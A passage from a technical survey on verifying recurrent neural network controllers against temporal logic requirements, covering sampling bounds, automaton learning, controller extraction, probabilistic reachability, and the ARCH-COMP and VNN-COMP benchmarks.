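A program can often monitor an STL formula directly. For "the temperature has stayed below 80 degrees for the last ten samples", it stores ten numbers and checks that their maximum is below 80. The verdict is exact, and there is no network to verify. The program can report a violation of an "always" formula at the first bad sample. When the sensors measure everything in the formula and the delay before a verdict is acceptable, a learned monitor only adds a source of error.

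A network that gives an early verdict can be useful when the system can't wait for the exact one. In the maze experiments, the exact monitor's 38.2% figure reflects future samples that it did not yet have, and the formula above is decided at most six steps later. The plain recurrent network gave a verdict immediately but was wrong 29% of the time. The two monitors work well together if an early alarm triggers a reversible action, such as slowing down, which the exact verdict then confirms or cancels.

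A learned monitor is also useful when no formula over the measured signals is available. A battery's charge has to be inferred from voltage, current and temperature, and the CERN classifier learned from scans that experts had labelled. Without a formula to compare the monitor with, the verifier needs a model of how the fault appears in the sensor readings. If it has no such model, it can prove that noise does not change the verdict on a recorded fault, but not that the monitor will detect a new fault.

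## Using samples or a simpler stand-in when exact checking is out of reach

Running a recurrent network takes little computation, even when the network is too large to verify exactly. An ordinary computer can run an LSTM with several hundred units thousands of times, although exact MILP methods can't handle a network of that size. The results can be used to bound how often the system violates its requirement, or to help build a small model that an exact checker can handle.

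### What a clean set of runs proves

For each run, a program draws the starting state and the disturbances at random, simulates the system, and evaluates the formula on the whole path. Suppose that $N$ independent runs contain no violation. If the probability of a violation were $\varepsilon$ or more, the chance of such a clean result would be at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. A tester can therefore say with confidence $1-\delta$ that the probability is below $\varepsilon$ once

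$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \delta$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this takes 688 runs. The number does not depend on the size of the network, the number of steps or the formula, as long as each run is long enough to decide the formula.

Raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% only doubles the number of runs, to 1,375. Establishing a lower bound on the violation probability can take far more, with 6,905 runs needed to get below 0.1% and 6.9 million to get below one in a million. The LSTM robot controller from the first section, which succeeded from all 1,000 random starts in one task, has a failure probability below 0.7% by this formula, at 99.9% confidence.

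If some runs do fail, the tester has to estimate the violation rate. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate, with confidence $1-\delta$, if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

An estimate to within one percentage point at 99.9% confidence takes 38,005 runs.

These guarantees leave a lot out. A violation probability just under 1% still means almost ten failures in 1,000 missions. The bound also says nothing about adversarial inputs, because an attacker looks for exactly the inputs that random sampling almost never produces. (GoTube, the sampling method for continuous-time networks, has a different aim, since its confidence level concerns an enclosure of all paths.)

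The bound holds only for the distribution that the runs came from. If conditions change so that some runs become up to five times as likely, a bound of 1% becomes 5%. If runs that were impossible in testing become possible, no bound remains. Repeated testing also weakens the result, because a team that retrains its network after every failed test and stops at the first pass gives a bad network several chances to pass. With five attempts at $\delta = 0.001$, the risk of accepting a bad network can reach 0.005, even with fresh samples each time.

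### Learning an automaton from the network

Random testing checks each sequence independently, whereas automaton learning uses the network's outputs to build a small model of the network, then searches that model for violations. The network must take symbols from a finite alphabet as input and output yes or no, so a user must first group real-valued readings into ranges. The requirement must also be a finite automaton, which a program can generate from an LTL formula over finite sequences.

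Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, combine this idea with model checking. Their method uses L*, a learning algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987:

1. The learner runs the network on short sequences and records the answers. It assumes that two sequences lead to the same state if no continuation tried so far separates them. This gives a finite automaton, the hypothesis.
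2. A standard algorithm checks whether the requirement allows every sequence that the hypothesis accepts.
3. If it finds a forbidden sequence, the program replays it on the network. If the network accepts it too, the violation is real and the search ends. If not, the hypothesis was wrong, and the learner uses the sequence to refine it.
4. If the hypothesis meets the requirement, the program compares it with the network on random sequences. If the network accepts a sequence that the hypothesis rejects, the learner refines the hypothesis. If no such sequence turns up, the result is "satisfied", with an error bound of the kind described above.

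For example, the one-neuron alarm from the previous section has state $h_t = \tanh(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ and is on when $h_t$ is at least 0.8. Each reading $x_t$ is either 1 (F, for fault) or 0 (Q, for quiet), and the alarm should be on only after two faults in a row.

The learner begins with the empty sequence, F and Q. None of them raises the alarm, so the first hypothesis is an automaton that never raises it. This automaton meets the requirement, but the random comparison soon finds FF, which brings the state to 0.881. After a few more queries, the learner has an automaton with three states: no fault so far, an earlier fault with the alarm now off, and alarm on. In this automaton, every F after the first raises the alarm, however many quiet readings come in between.

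The shortest forbidden sequence that this hypothesis accepts is FQF. Replaying it on the network produces the states 0.762, 0.363 and 0.828, so the alarm comes on and the violation is real. If the checker had returned FQQF instead, the replay would have ended at 0.797 with the alarm off, and the learner would have had to refine its automaton.

### How well property-directed verification works

Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained 30 LSTMs on sequences from random automata. Their design allows up to 600 units in each of four layers, far more than the exact methods have handled. They checked 138 requirements that a perfectly trained network would satisfy, with a limit of ten minutes each:

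| Method | Violations found | Average length of counterexample | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 111 symbols | 92 s |
| Extracting an automaton first, then checking it | 30 | 7 symbols | 444 s |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 11 symbols | 21 s |

The main benefit is short counterexamples, which are easier to understand and often reveal a pattern. One network wrongly accepted the sequence ABCEE. The learned automaton had a loop at ABCE, and the network also accepted every sequence that repeated ABCE up to 100 times before the final E. The method found such loops for 81 of its 109 counterexamples.

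The advantage in speed is less clear. Random testing used a Hoeffding-type formula that asks for 16.6 million sequences, while the property-directed method used a formula that asks for about 16,600 in its first comparison. At the measured speed, random testing would take about an hour and a half to get through 16.6 million sequences. The 16 cases in which it found nothing must therefore have run into the ten-minute limit, and they account for about 70 of the 92 seconds. In the other cases it took about 25 seconds on average, close to the property-directed method. (The paper's algorithm for random testing also swaps $\varepsilon$ and the confidence parameter in the formula. This makes no difference here because both were 0.0005, but anyone who reuses it with other values should swap them back.)

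In a second experiment, seven LSTMs were trained to recognise chains of contacts between people, as in contact tracing. Random testing and the property-directed method both found a violation in every network, in about half a second on average. The property-directed counterexamples all contained just two people, whereas the training chains had between 5 and 15. These violations matter only if such short chains occur in use.

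### Learning the violations directly

Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, apply L* to the set of violations instead of the network's whole behaviour. For each sequence, the program checks whether the network accepts it and the requirement forbids it. The requirement can be any program that returns yes or no, including another neural network.

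In both methods, a reported violation is certain because the network has accepted the forbidden sequence, but a pass is only probable. Until the on-the-fly method finds a violation, its hypothesis is that there are none, so it can only search at random. A pass means that this random testing found no failures. Learning helps only after the first violation, when it can describe the whole family of similar ones. Property-directed verification instead learns the network's general behavior, so its model can lead to forbidden sequences that random sampling would be unlikely to produce.

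These are some of the results of Mayr and colleagues:

| Network | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise controller | No braking before a "gas" or "acc" event | Passed 66,847 random sequences in 0.5 s |
| Online shop | No purchase with an empty cart | Violated, first found after 0.7 to 3.9 s |
| Online shop | No two purchases in a row | Violated, first found after 37 to 81 s |
| Classifier of system logs | A log with a symbol seen only in abnormal logs is never "normal" | Violated, first found after 1.3 to 5.6 s |
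| DNA classifier | Accepts only sequences with a TATA-box, a marker near the start of some genes | Passed 105,967 random sequences in 868 s |

The ranges cover averages under different settings. The shop results are a check of the method, since Mayr and colleagues planted violations in the training data. The log classifier is the most convincing case. On a test set of 33,600 logs, it labelled no abnormal log as normal, yet the method needed only seconds to find sequences that the classifier got wrong.

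The cruise controller shows why replaying counterexamples on the network matters. Mayr and colleagues extracted automata from the network before checking the requirement, and five of the automata violated it. They then drew two million random sequences, none of which confirmed any of these violations on the network.

Another network recognised correctly nested brackets of two types with 99.6% accuracy. Judging by the running times, four of the five runs at the loosest setting passed the network within milliseconds, while the fifth found a violation. These results are consistent because a pass meant only that the violation probability was below 0.5%, with 99.5% confidence.

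A pass can also be uninformative when the network accepts very few sequences. If it accepts one random sequence in 10,000 and the bound is one in 1,000, it passes even if every sequence it accepts is a violation. The DNA result has this weakness, since the test used random strings of A, C, G and T, and a network that rejected all of them would have passed. Mayr and colleagues conclude that the network approximates the requirement, but the test does not check for TATA sequences that the network rejects. The number of random sequences the network accepted is therefore worth reporting.

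### Replacing the network with a finite-state controller

A stand-in can also replace the network. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, convert a recurrent controller into one with a few memory states. The plant must be a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model with finitely many states in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. The controller sees only an observation, which several states may share.

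The smallest example has three states that look the same to the controller, which must reach a target with a probability of at least 0.9. A controller without memory that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3. With two memory states, the controller can alternate between going up and down, which meets the requirement.

To extract such a controller, Carr and colleagues add a small network that compresses the hidden state into $B$ numbers, each $-1$, 0 or 1. This allows at most $3^B$ memory states, of which usually only a few occur. They build the finite-state controller by simulating the network and recording which memory state follows which.

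Combining this controller with the POMDP leaves no open choices, only states and probabilities. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can then calculate the probability that the system satisfies an LTL formula. If it is too low, the method looks at the controller's decisions in the critical states. If they are close to random, the network needs more training. If they are clear-cut but wrong, the controller gets more memory. (One passage in the paper states this rule the other way round, but the formula and the worked example agree with this version.)

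In the largest test, whose model had 160,000 states, a robot had to avoid fixed and moving obstacles until it reached its target. The extracted controller needed only nine memory states and succeeded with probability 0.98. The procedure took 2.3 hours, including ten rounds of retraining. PRISM's POMDP solver ran out of memory on a version with 625 states. The paper says its controllers come within 2% of the optimum, but in two of the smaller tests their expected cost was 9% and 10% above the best known value.

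The guarantee covers the extracted controller in the POMDP, not the recurrent network. The simplest way to use it is to deploy the extracted controller. If the network stays in use, one can run both side by side from random starts and compare their actions. If fewer than 1% of runs contain any disagreement, their violation probabilities differ by less than one percentage point. By the formula at the start of this section, 688 runs without a disagreement would establish with 99.9% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 1%.

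### Sampling states, paths and outputs

Several methods return a probability instead of a verdict, but the probabilities do not all mean the same thing.

In *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques*, Vengertsev and Sherman (2020) treat a recurrent network as a transition system and estimate by sampling how often it satisfies LTL properties. They tested two networks that predict the next character of a text. Both satisfied properties of single states more often than temporal ones. In their slides, they add that neither network met its properties often enough to count as safe.

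For single states, sampling a small fraction of the possible cases was enough for an accurate estimate, but temporal properties required up to 20% of them. This percentage shrinks as the network gets larger because, by Hoeffding's inequality, the number of samples needed does not grow with the number of possible cases.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, calculate which outputs a ReLU network can produce from a given set of input sequences. If some outputs violate the formula, their tool samples from the possible outputs and reports the fraction that satisfies it. This fraction, which the paper calls a probability, is a share of the outputs, not of the inputs.

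The difference can be large. Suppose a network computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for inputs spread evenly between $-9$ and 1, and $y$ should be at most 0.5. This holds for 95% of the inputs. But the outputs range from 0 to 1, and only half of that range is at most 0.5, so the reported value would be 50%. Finding out how often a system fails therefore requires sampling the inputs.

The experiments used networks with random weights and at most 34 hidden units, on sequences of three to six steps. They tested temporal properties on networks with only two and six hidden units. One property, that a rising input leads to the second class, received a value of 17.4%, and each check took less than half a second. These results show that the method runs, but not that it works on trained networks of useful size.

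### Probabilities from reachable sets

In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues calculate the probability that a whole temporal formula holds, without sampling. Their tool builds on the star sets from the previous section. A ProbStar is a star set whose vectors have coefficients $\alpha$ that follow a normal distribution cut off at the edges of the set. Starting states near the centre are therefore more likely than those near the edge.

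The sets at all time steps share the same coefficients, so the tool can translate a formula into a condition on $\alpha$. This keeps the steps of each path together, which solves the earlier problem with paths P and Q. If the system follows P with probability 0.6 and Q with probability 0.4, it is at the goal at step 1 with probability 0.6 and at step 2 with probability 0.4, but never at both steps. The probability of reaching the goal is $0.6 + 0.4 - 0 = 1$. With $n$ overlapping alternatives, the exact calculation can need $2^n - 1$ terms, so the tool can also return a lower and an upper bound.

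The tool tested this logic, ProbStarTL, on a cruise controller with a feedforward network and a linear plant. For 50 steps, the tool took 29 seconds, compared with 357 seconds for the method of Hashemi and colleagues, which uses a ReLU network to compute the robustness margin.

StarV reported a probability of 0.9512, although the other method found a positive margin for every start. StarV probably counts the starting states it cut off as not satisfying the formula. The probability that four independent normal variables all lie within 2.5 standard deviations of their means is also 0.9512, so if that was the starting set, every start in it satisfies the formula. One should divide a value below 1 by the probability of the starting set before reading it as a sign of violations.

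Other published values need checking too. In *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025), the formula is true if the gap between two cars becomes unsafe at some time in the first $T$ steps and remains unsafe for five more. The reported probability is about 1.9% for $T = 20$ and 1.2% for $T = 30$. For the same system and starting set, this probability cannot fall as $T$ grows, because any path that meets the formula for $T = 20$ also meets it for $T = 30$.

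On a feedforward network for aircraft collision avoidance, the exact method gave a violation probability of 0.0000091. At that probability, ten million random samples should contain about 91 violations, but the sampled rate corresponds to only four. Either one of the values is wrong or they refer to different distributions. Either way, a simple random test is a useful check on the exact method.

ProbStarTL does not yet cover recurrent controllers, and Tran and colleagues list adding them as future work. StarV accepts LSTM and GRU networks, but the experiments with them test only robustness to input noise.

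### Which memories can occur

Marzari and Marchesini introduced RNN-ProVe in May 2026 for recurrent controllers trained by reinforcement learning. For a given situation, it estimates the fraction of possible hidden states that would make the controller choose a forbidden action. The difficulty is excluding hidden states that no real history can produce. Including them inflated the collision rate more than tenfold in the grid experiment from the first section.

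While the controller trains, the tool records which hidden states occur in which situations. It then trains a classifier to recognise hidden states that are feasible in a given situation. To check a situation, it draws hidden states at random, keeps those the classifier accepts, and counts how many lead to the forbidden action. The stated margin of error is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty of that measurement, and the sampling error of the count. The last two come from Hoeffding's inequality.

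In the first three tasks below, one agent must avoid obstacles on a grid. In the others, two agents must push a box together.

| Task | GRU units | Estimated violations | Stated margin at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 1.42% | ±1.00 points |
| 8 × 8 grid | 8 | 13.37% | ±1.05 points |
| 16 × 16 grid | 12 | 0.79% | ±2.61 points |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 16 | 1.18% | ±1.76 points |
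| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 | 1.73% | ±2.12 points |

Once the classifier was built, each estimate took less than 0.05 seconds. An exact calculation gave almost the same results as the estimates on the two smallest grids, but took 223 and 1,051 seconds. On the third grid, it did not finish within 45 minutes. The 8 × 8 result is the most useful, because the controllers had performed well in training and the violations were concentrated in a few cells near obstacles. In the last three rows, the margin is larger than the estimate, so the true rate could be zero or more than twice the estimate.

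The margin may also be too small. On the 16 × 16 grid, the tool kept only 12.7% of the hidden states it drew, and the classifier's error rate was 1.64%. If that rate applies to all the states drawn, wrongly accepted states could make up about 13% of those kept, far more than the stated margin of 2.61 points. The proof doesn't account for this because it treats violations as a share of all hidden states, while the tool reports them as a share of those it keeps. On the two smaller grids, the classifier was accurate enough that this made little difference.

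For a team, the tool reports the failure rate of the worst agent. A team of two fails if either agent does, so its failure rate could be up to twice as high. The tool also counts all feasible hidden states equally, however often they occur, so the result is not the failure rate in operation. It checks a single action, not a temporal formula.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | What the result guarantees | Size reached |
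|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs | Ability to run the system | Violation probability below a bound, for the sampled distribution | No limit from the method |
| Property-directed verification | Answers to chosen symbol sequences; requirement as an automaton | A violation is certain; a pass is probable | LSTMs with up to 600 units per layer |
| On-the-fly checking | Answers to chosen symbol sequences; requirement as a program | A violation is certain; a pass is a random test | 29 symbols; sequences of 50 symbols |
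| Finite-state controller | Hidden states and a POMDP of the plant | Probability for the extracted controller in the model | 160,000 plant states, 9 memory states |
| Share of outputs (Liang and colleagues) | All weights; ReLU only | Whether the formula always holds; if not, a sampled share of outputs | 34 hidden units, 3 steps |
| ProbStarTL | All weights; linear plant | Probability for normally distributed starts | 50 steps, feedforward controllers only |
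| RNN-ProVe | Hidden states and plant states from training | Estimated share of feasible hidden states that lead to a forbidden action | 32 GRU units per agent, two agents |

For a recurrent controller with a real-valued plant and a bounded temporal formula, sampling random runs is the only method in the table that applies directly. The automaton methods need a finite alphabet, and the finite-state controller needs a finite model of the plant. A user can meet these conditions by dividing the real values into ranges, but the result then holds for the simplified system, and the effect of the rounding needs a separate check.

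## Choosing a benchmark and reading its results

A benchmark lets researchers compare a new method with earlier ones, and its published results show roughly what a tool can handle. The most useful benchmark resembles the system to be checked in its time model, horizon and property.

### Benchmarks with a recurrent network

| Benchmark | Network size | Time model | Horizon | Starting set or inputs | Property | Temporal formula checked? |
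|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRNN attractor | 5 neurons | continuous | 10 s | ranges 0.02 wide | inside a box at the end | no |
| CTRNN pendulum | 5 neurons | continuous | simulated only | one point | none | no |
| CTRNN cart-pole | 8 neurons | continuous | 2 s | within 0.0001 of a point | inside a box at the end | no |
| Pendulum, staying upright | 16 units | steps | 8 | up to π/64 from upright | tilt after *n* steps | for one step at a time |
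| Lunar Lander | 2 layers of 32 | steps | 10 | uncertain wind | tilt after *t* steps | for one step at a time |
| Gymnasium cart-pole | 16 to 32 units | steps | unbounded | cart centred, pole vertical | always within limits | yes |
| Pendulum, getting upright | 10 to 20 units | steps | unbounded | uncertain position | eventually upright | yes |
| PettingZoo Simple Spread | 2 or 4 agents, 16 units each | steps | 18 | anywhere in the square | reach a landmark and stay, or keep returning | yes, nested |
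| Image strips and pen strokes | 16 to 64 units | steps | up to 45 | noise radius up to 0.1 | same decision | no |
| Speaker recognition | about 220 neurons, few with memory | steps | 20 | each input ±0.01 | same decision | no |
| Steam condenser | not reported | continuous | 35 s | input from 3.99 to 4.01 | pressure in range from 30 to 35 s | yes, by testing only |

Lunar Lander is a good first choice for bounded checks of a controller because Hosseini and colleagues timed three methods on it under the same conditions. Simple Spread suits nested formulas. The Gymnasium cart-pole is a poor benchmark until someone reruns it, because its published results contradict each other. Outside engineering, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues study recurrent classifiers that neuroscientists train on the same decision-making tasks as humans and animals (*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive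 Tasks via Reachability Analysis*).

The steam condenser is the only row with a recurrent controller, a continuous-time plant and an STL formula. It belongs to the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly group of friendly competitions between verification tools. Falsification tools search for an input that violates a formula and do not try to prove it. The condenser's formula is

$$G_{[30,35]}(87 \le \text{pressure} \le 87.5)$$

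*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists no violation found by any tool for the condenser, although each tool could run ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations. One algorithm, Part-X, also estimates what share of the possible inputs violates a formula. Its 95% upper bound for the condenser was at most 0.0027%, but these bounds are unreliable. For one gearbox requirement, Part-X found violations in all ten trials and still gave an upper bound of zero.

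### The ARCH-COMP category for neural-network controllers

ARCH-COMP has had a separate category for proofs about neural-network controllers since 2019. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved boundaries. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant, JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes.

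All the controllers are feedforward. The results below combine the four tools, and "open" means that no tool settled the benchmark on its full starting set.

| Plant | State variables | Controller | Control steps | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 50 | keep a safe distance | proved |
| TORA (cart with a rotating weight) | 4 | three networks, each with 3 hidden layers | 10 or 20 | reach a box, or stay in one | 3 proved |
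| Unicycle | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 50 | reach a box | proved |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft) | 3, plus the last advisory | nine networks with 5 layers of 20 | 10 | avoid a near-collision | 3 proved, 5 refuted |
| Single pendulum | 2 | size not stated | 20 | stay in range from 0.5 to 1 s | proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | two networks, size not stated | 20 | stay in a box | 1 proved, 1 refuted |
| Airplane | 12 | size not stated | 20 | stay within limits | refuted |
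| Attitude control | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | 30 | avoid a region | proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 50 | reach an altitude band and stay | proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 | keep below a speed limit that depends on distance | open |
| Navigation | 4 | two networks with 2 layers of 64 | 30 | avoid an obstacle and end at the goal | 2 proved |
| CartPole | 4 | size not stated | 500 | stay near the centre from 8 to 10 s | open |

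Some plants have several controllers or scenarios, so there are 23 instances in all. The tools proved 14 of them, refuted seven and left two open. Individually, they did as follows:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

CORA's total includes CartPole only with each starting range cut to 40% of its original width. One of immrax's two refutations is doubtful because the results table lists attitude control as falsified, but the text describes it as verified.

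VerticalCAS comes closest to a controller with memory. The advisory it gave one second earlier determines which of its nine networks it uses. A verifier therefore has to track one of nine values, which is much easier than enclosing a vector of real numbers.

The properties go only slightly beyond reaching a goal or avoiding a region. The single pendulum and CartPole add a time window, and navigation combines an obstacle with a goal. The quadrotor has to reach an altitude band and remain there, within a five-second horizon. This requirement sets no minimum stay, so a quadrotor that enters the band at the last moment passes, even though the wording suggests a nested formula.

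A proposal listed in EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026) may also bring temporal logic into the competition, through a suite of LTL benchmarks for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches. The suite includes an overtaking car and a ten-dimensional drivetrain, but the proposal's abstract does not mention neural networks.

### Recurrent networks in VNN-COMP

In VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural-network verifiers, tools check networks without a plant. Brix, Müller and colleagues define the task as proving that every input in a given set produces an output in another given set, which doesn't involve time.

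The organisers of VNN-COMP suggested recurrent networks as a possible category for 2025, but none of the 25 benchmarks listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) contained one. Three of the seven ranked tools, α,β-CROWN, NNV and PyRAT, list support for recurrent networks, but the competition did not test it. The organisers planned the next edition for July 2026 in Lisbon, according to VNN-COMP's *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, so its benchmark list is also worth checking.

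The competition's file format would already allow some recurrent benchmarks. Two of the 2025 benchmarks build part of the requirement into the network, because the format cannot express it directly. A benchmark designer could do the same for a bounded STL formula by attaching the margin-computing network of Hashemi and colleagues to an unrolled ReLU controller and a piecewise-linear plant. The verifier would then have to prove that the combined network's output is positive.

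In another 2025 benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, the task is to check a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor model. Such a function measures progress towards a resting point. For a recurrent controller, it would also have to depend on the hidden state.

### How to read a reported success

The width of the starting set is the first thing to check. JuliaReach could not prove the quadrotor benchmark on the full set, but it succeeded with the range of each of the six uncertain variables narrowed to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the volume. The results table lists its result as "unknown" but gives the time for the smaller set, 9.5 seconds. CORA proved the benchmark on the full set in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split that set into 1,024 parts and took 3,466 seconds. CORA's CartPole proof covers only 2.6% of the intended volume, because the range of each of the four variables was narrowed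 to 0.4 of its width (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026).

A benchmark can also be harder when its starting set is close to the limit. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking benchmark to its nonlinear speed limit, but a second likely reason is that the spacecraft can start very close to that limit. At the nearest starting position, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the highest starting speed is 0.396, so an enclosure that is 2% too wide gives "unknown". JuliaReach proved the property with the range of starting velocities halved, which widens the gap to about 0.2 metres per second.

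A benchmark's horizon is usually more informative in control steps than in seconds. CartPole lasts ten seconds, half as long as the longest TORA run, but its controller acts 500 times, compared with at most 50 in the other benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the enclosures too wide, and in a recurrent controller the hidden state would carry additional error from each step to the next. A longer horizon makes an "always" property harder to satisfy but an "eventually" property easier, because the system has more time to reach its goal.

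Results also depend on whether the controller updates its action continuously or holds each action until the next step. Three tools proved the single-pendulum property for a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds. The same network violates the property when it updates continuously, as immrax models it.

#### Settings and time limits

A tool's developers usually choose its settings. The CORA team tuned the tool's parameters for every ARCH-COMP benchmark, and JuliaReach used error tolerances from 0.5 down to 0.000000001. The reported running times don't include the work of finding these values. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, on nonlinear systems, that most tools need many parameters because results are sensitive to the nonlinearity and the starting set. In one of the report's chemical-reaction runs, JuliaReach changed its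 tolerance partway through.

Results from settings tuned to a benchmark show what an expert can achieve on a known problem. A new user should try the published settings on a slightly different starting set before relying on them. VNN-COMP limits this tuning by having teams fix their parameters before the organisers release the final test instances.

A timeout shows only that a particular implementation did not finish within the limit. JuliaReach needed 40 minutes for one double-pendulum instance in 2025 and 14 minutes in 2026, after its developers rewrote the underlying libraries. With a 30-minute limit, the result would have been a timeout in 2025 and a proof in 2026. In VNN-COMP, the person who proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which cannot total more than six hours per benchmark.

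VNN-COMP scores also need careful interpretation. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points, even if it solved only a few instances. A wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one earns, but the results can still include "property holds" verdicts that are not proofs. Kaulen and colleagues describe such verdicts from one participant, SobolBox, as "high-confidence but unsound" because the tool relies on sampling.

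#### Properties that are too easy or impossible

A refutation needs only one bad run, so false properties can make a tool look fast. On VerticalCAS, CORA and CROWN-Reach refuted five instances in at most 0.2 seconds each. Four of these would be false for any controller. In two of them, the aircraft starts at most 133 feet above another one, descends at 28.5 feet per second and must stay more than 100 feet away. Even if it immediately used the strongest climb acceleration in the model, a third of gravity, it would be at most 97.5 feet away after two seconds:

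$$133 - 2 \times 28.5 + \tfrac12 \times 10.73 \times 2^2 \approx 97.5$$

In the other two, the aircraft descends at 25.5 feet per second. From the lowest starting height, 129 feet, it would be at most 99.5 feet away. We therefore learn nothing about the networks from these four refutations.

Some true properties are just as uninformative. All four tools proved the property in the cruise-control benchmark, but a car that neither accelerates nor brakes would also satisfy it. From the worst starting state, the gap would shrink from 79 to about 67 metres in five seconds, still above the required distance of about 52 metres. The single pendulum is a better test because it has to move towards the upright position and would fall away from that position without a controller.

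Instance names can also mislead. The "less robust" double-pendulum controller passed and the "more robust" one failed, but the second had to meet tighter limits. Its angles and velocities had to stay between −1.5 and 1.5, while those of the first could range from −1.7 to 2.

Violations become harder to find as a property gets closer to being true. In another ARCH-COMP benchmark, a neural network positions a floating magnet. After any large error, the magnet must come close to its target within two seconds and stay there for one second. The tool Ψ-TaLiRo found a violation in all ten trials with a tolerance parameter of 0.03, but in none with 0.04. Other tools still found violations at 0.04, so a failed search is weak evidence that a property holds.

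### What a temporal benchmark for recurrent controllers needs

In 2018, Musau and Johnson proposed six extensions of their CTRNN benchmarks. Later work has carried out some of them, often for a different kind of network:

| Proposed extension | Later work |
|---|---|
| Combine a CTRNN with a controller | Partly done: the CTRNN cart-pole uses a CTRNN as the controller |
| Study multilayer and other recurrent networks | Done in discrete time, for example with Lunar Lander |
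| Compare the effects of training methods on reachable sets | Done for feedforward controllers in ARCH-COMP's navigation benchmark |
| Compare activation functions | Not part of the CTRNN benchmarks above |
| Linearise some CTRNNs | Not part of the CTRNN benchmarks above |
| Convert other networks into CTRNNs | Not part of the CTRNN benchmarks above |

The navigation benchmark shows why a benchmark for recurrent networks should include different training methods. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points. Musau and Johnson noted that adding neurons would make their benchmarks harder, but the 2026 tests of TNODEV still used the five-neuron attractor.

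A useful new benchmark would start with a task that requires memory. For example, a robot could have to visit region A within ten seconds and then region B within another ten:

$$F_{[0,10]}\big(\text{in } A \wedge F_{[0,10]}\,\text{in } B\big)$$

The starting set should include states that the robot also passes through after visiting A, so that a controller without memory cannot solve the task.

The benchmark also needs a precise file format. ARCH-COMP distributes its requirements as plain text, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard format for closed loops. A format for recurrent controllers would have to include the temporal formula, the control period and the allowed initial hidden states. It should also include a few reference runs, so that users can detect errors like the misprinted weights of the CTRNN attractor.

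The benchmark should offer a series of progressively larger starting sets and longer horizons, rather than one of each. Each tool could then report the largest set and longest horizon it can handle, which is more informative than "proved" or "unknown". Some instances should use a property that is false for the given controller but that a better controller could satisfy. The designers should also test every instance with a controller that does nothing. To limit tuning, the organisers could generate the final starting sets from a random seed after the teams submit their tools.

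The steam condenser would be a practical first benchmark because it already has a recurrent controller and an STL formula. Proof tools would need its equations and network weights in a format they can read, along with a set of initial hidden states. Its formula has only one temporal operator, so testing nested requirements would take another formula, such as one requiring the pressure to return to its range after a disturbance and stay there.

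## Judging whether a proof covers the deployed system

A proof about a closed loop is about a model, which consists of equations for the plant, a list of network weights and a set of starting states. The deployed system has a physical plant and a processor that rounds its results, and it may start in states outside that set. The proof can still cover the deployed system if that system stays close enough to the model, and the robustness margin shows how close.

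### How a margin carries over

Suppose that every real run stays within a distance $e$ of some run that the proof covers, at every moment. Suppose also that no atom changes faster than the state, so that moving the state by $e$ changes the atom's value by at most $e$. Then

$$\text{real margin} \ge \text{proved margin} - e$$

This follows because the margin is built from minima and maxima. If every number in a list shifts by at most $e$, the smallest and the largest also shift by at most $e$. "Not" only flips the sign. The margin therefore shifts by at most $e$, however deeply the formula nests its operators. If an atom can change $K$ times as fast as the state, the bound becomes $Ke$. For example, $K$ is about 57 when the state records an angle in radians and the atom uses degrees.

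In practice, this argument is weak when the network's error has only been measured on a sample, as with the attractor network. For the formula in the continuous-time section, subtracting the network's error of 0.0096 from the attractor's margin of 0.065 leaves a margin of 0.055. But Musau and Johnson observed that error on only 100 simulated paths, so it is not a bound. If the 100 starts were random, we could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that fewer than 6.7% of starts lead to a larger error.

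A verifier could replace the observation with a bound. Let $r$ be the difference between the network's rate of change of $x_1$ and the attractor's, $-0.2x_1$. The gap $d$ between the two paths then obeys

$$d' = -0.2\,d + r$$

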